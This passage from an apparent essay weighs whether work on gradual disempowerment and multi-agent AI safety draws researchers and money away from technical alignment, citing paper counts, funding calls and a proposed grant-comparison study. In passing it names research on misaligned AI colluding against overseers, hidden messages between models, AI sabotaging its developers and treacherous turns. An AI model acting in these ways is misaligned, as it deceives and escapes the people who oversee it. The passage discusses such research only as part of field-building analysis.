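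That is a small loss for the field as a whole, but people who argue that priorities were diluted are often worried about a much smaller group. Most of the researchers in the first row of the table work on company teams that improve models after their initial training, which is close to the work Critch expected industry to pay for anyway. Soares wants more people on problems like those in the last three rows, and the multi-agent areas already have several times as many researchers as any one of those rows. If ten people moved from natural abstractions to gradual disempowerment, the total would barely change, but there could be no one left working on natural abstractions.

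Three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026, and an automated classification labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. Of these, 657 were about interpretability, 457 about alignment training and 45 about multi-agent safety. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though one of the three conferences had not yet taken place that year.

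Most of this growth came from outside the established safety field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 that could be checked did. It is therefore unlikely that new topics can only gain researchers by taking them from old ones. However, the newcomers may not be good substitutes for the people who moved, and many of their papers may have little bearing on catastrophic risk. Conference papers also leave out much of the work on slow failure, which often appears in essays and reports.

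The categories also overlap. The online edition of Arb Research's review lists *Agentic Interpretability: A Strategy Against Gradual Disempowerment* under an interpretability area with 30 to 60 staff. Anyone counting the paper's five authors would have to decide whether they had left technical alignment, and they probably hadn't.

### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers in the same classification, compared with 10 for the next most common philanthropic funder. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months, and more if enough applications were good.

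Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, and none was about gradual disempowerment, economic influence or the design of institutions. The closest were tests of whether misaligned AI systems could collude against their overseers, and research on hidden meanings in the messages that models send each other. Open Philanthropy said it was especially interested in AI that accidentally develops goals in conflict with those of its developers and users. It also wanted methods that would still work on AI far more capable than people.

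Six years after *What failure looks like*, Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder in the field, was still putting tens of millions of dollars into the older technical problem. Its list of research subjects came out too soon after *Gradual Disempowerment* to show any effect of that paper. Open Philanthropy said that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew. It also had a separate call for governance proposals, which could have funded work on slow failure.

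Funding for multi-agent research grew. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (June 2026) invited proposals on the risks of large populations of AI agents owned by different people and companies. (ARIA is a British research funding agency.) It offers grants of up to $1 million each to build simulated markets, study how networks of agents fail, test the systems that agents use to identify themselves and make commitments, or develop ways to monitor whole populations of agents.

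The foundation gives nearly the same reason as Critch did. It expects market forces to deal with some of these problems and others to "fall through the gaps". *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* cites Critch and Krueger's 2020 report as one of more than a dozen earlier works, but names three recent papers as the direct inspiration. It also notes that companies are already deploying agents that deal with one another. The fund might therefore exist even if nobody had ever written about a production web. It funds technical research, and none of its four areas concerns wages, taxes or citizens' influence over their governments.

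Some official priorities have broadened too. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities, has a chapter on "societal resilience" alongside its chapter on control. The newer chapter covers monitoring AI ecosystems and the institutions AI agents will need. Listing a subject in a report takes little effort, though, and doesn't show that anyone moved to work on it.

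A project can take money from technical alignment without taking researchers from it. ResearchConnect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* describes a call that aims to bring in people from outside computer science and machine learning, and it lists the economics of AI among the fields that need them. An economist recruited this way probably wouldn't have done alignment research, but if the funder's AI budget was fixed, the grant might otherwise have gone to an alignment researcher. Funders know whether their budgets were fixed, but they don't disclose this in their public calls.

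### People who could do either

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told a reader that the risk of a treacherous turn, or sudden betrayal by an AI, was still underfunded in absolute terms. He added that gradual disempowerment, his own subject, was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline", meaning that it has fewer projects that someone with a grant could start immediately.

He gave two reasons why people might not need to choose between technical alignment and gradual disempowerment. The two may need somewhat different skills, in which case few people would be giving up one to work on the other. Gradual disempowerment may also be part of the alignment problem or an extension of it, since an AI aligned with one person or organisation would at some point start trying to solve it for them.

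The first reason applies better to economists and political scientists than to Duvenaud. Before *Gradual Disempowerment*, he worked on tests of whether AI models could sabotage their developers, which is research on treacherous turns. Some of the people who started work on gradual disempowerment could therefore do technical alignment, even if the economists and political scientists it needs next can't. The second reason is harder to assess because it assumes that the AI would already be aligned, which depends on someone doing the technical work first.

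Duvenaud also said he had spent two years asking people at the major laboratories, including founders, how, in detail, things would go well after AGI. He said most had hardly thought about it. The closest he found to a plan was a checklist by Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, which barely covered power and the state. If he is right, slow failure had taken up little of the laboratories' attention.

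The alignment researcher who found Kulveit's argument important kept to his own work, so no displacement happened in his case. But he thought some others who were working on technical alignment or governance, or considering it, should maybe try to make progress on gradual disempowerment instead. Critch had similarly advised new researchers to favour problems with many systems and stakeholders. Such advice was intended to cause displacement, but nobody has reported how many people followed it.

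Career advice from 80,000 Hours could have a wider effect. In its profile of gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours says it is unclear what anyone could do about the problem, but that more people should work on clarifying it and perhaps on how to address it. The recommendation is fairly cautious, and the career incentives Kulveit described would work against it.

Technical alignment can also take people from other subjects. When Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic to work on alignment, one writer who had long wanted more philosophers in the field was surprised to feel bad about it. The writer realised they had really wanted philosophers to work on problems that most people don't yet recognise. A reader counted gradual disempowerment among these problems.

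### How to measure displacement

No available data separate new effort from diverted effort. Headcounts show where people work and funding calls show what funders will pay for, but *d* depends on what would have happened otherwise. Asking people in the new field what they would have done instead is a start, though their memories will be unreliable and they have a reason to say that their field took nothing from technical alignment.

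A better measurement would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant for work on slow failure or multi-agent safety with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar in ability and interests, so what the unsuccessful applicants did is roughly what the successful ones would have done without the money. Suppose that two years later, 20 of 50 unsuccessful applicants are working on technical alignment, compared with 5 of 50 successful ones. The grants then displaced about 15 people from alignment for every 50 they supported, which makes *d* about 30 per cent. If the unsuccessful applicants have mostly gone back to economics or to making AI more capable, *d* is close to zero.

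The Cooperative AI Foundation's fund could provide such a comparison, because applications closed in August 2026 and the foundation planned to announce its decisions that autumn. The funders would need to keep their rankings, follow both groups, and decide beforehand what counts as technical alignment, since much of the research they are paying for could be classified either way. To measure displaced money as well as people, they could record which proposals they would have funded instead.

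This would measure the effect of a grant, which could differ from the effect of a story. To estimate a story's effect, training programmes that cover both subjects could ask applicants to rank their choices and name what they had read that influenced them. Their answers would give a first estimate of *R*, the number of people slow-failure stories brought into technical alignment. The programmes should also ask which kind of alignment work applicants have in mind, because five people are much easier to replace on a company's post-training team than in a field of ten.

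Measures against slow failure need to be counted in the same detail. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* notes that nobody knows how much of the danger of extreme power concentration comes from deliberate power grabs and how much from gradual disempowerment, and that people often work on measures that help with only one. Counting all of these measures under "slow failure" would overstate how much attention slow-failure stories had attracted.
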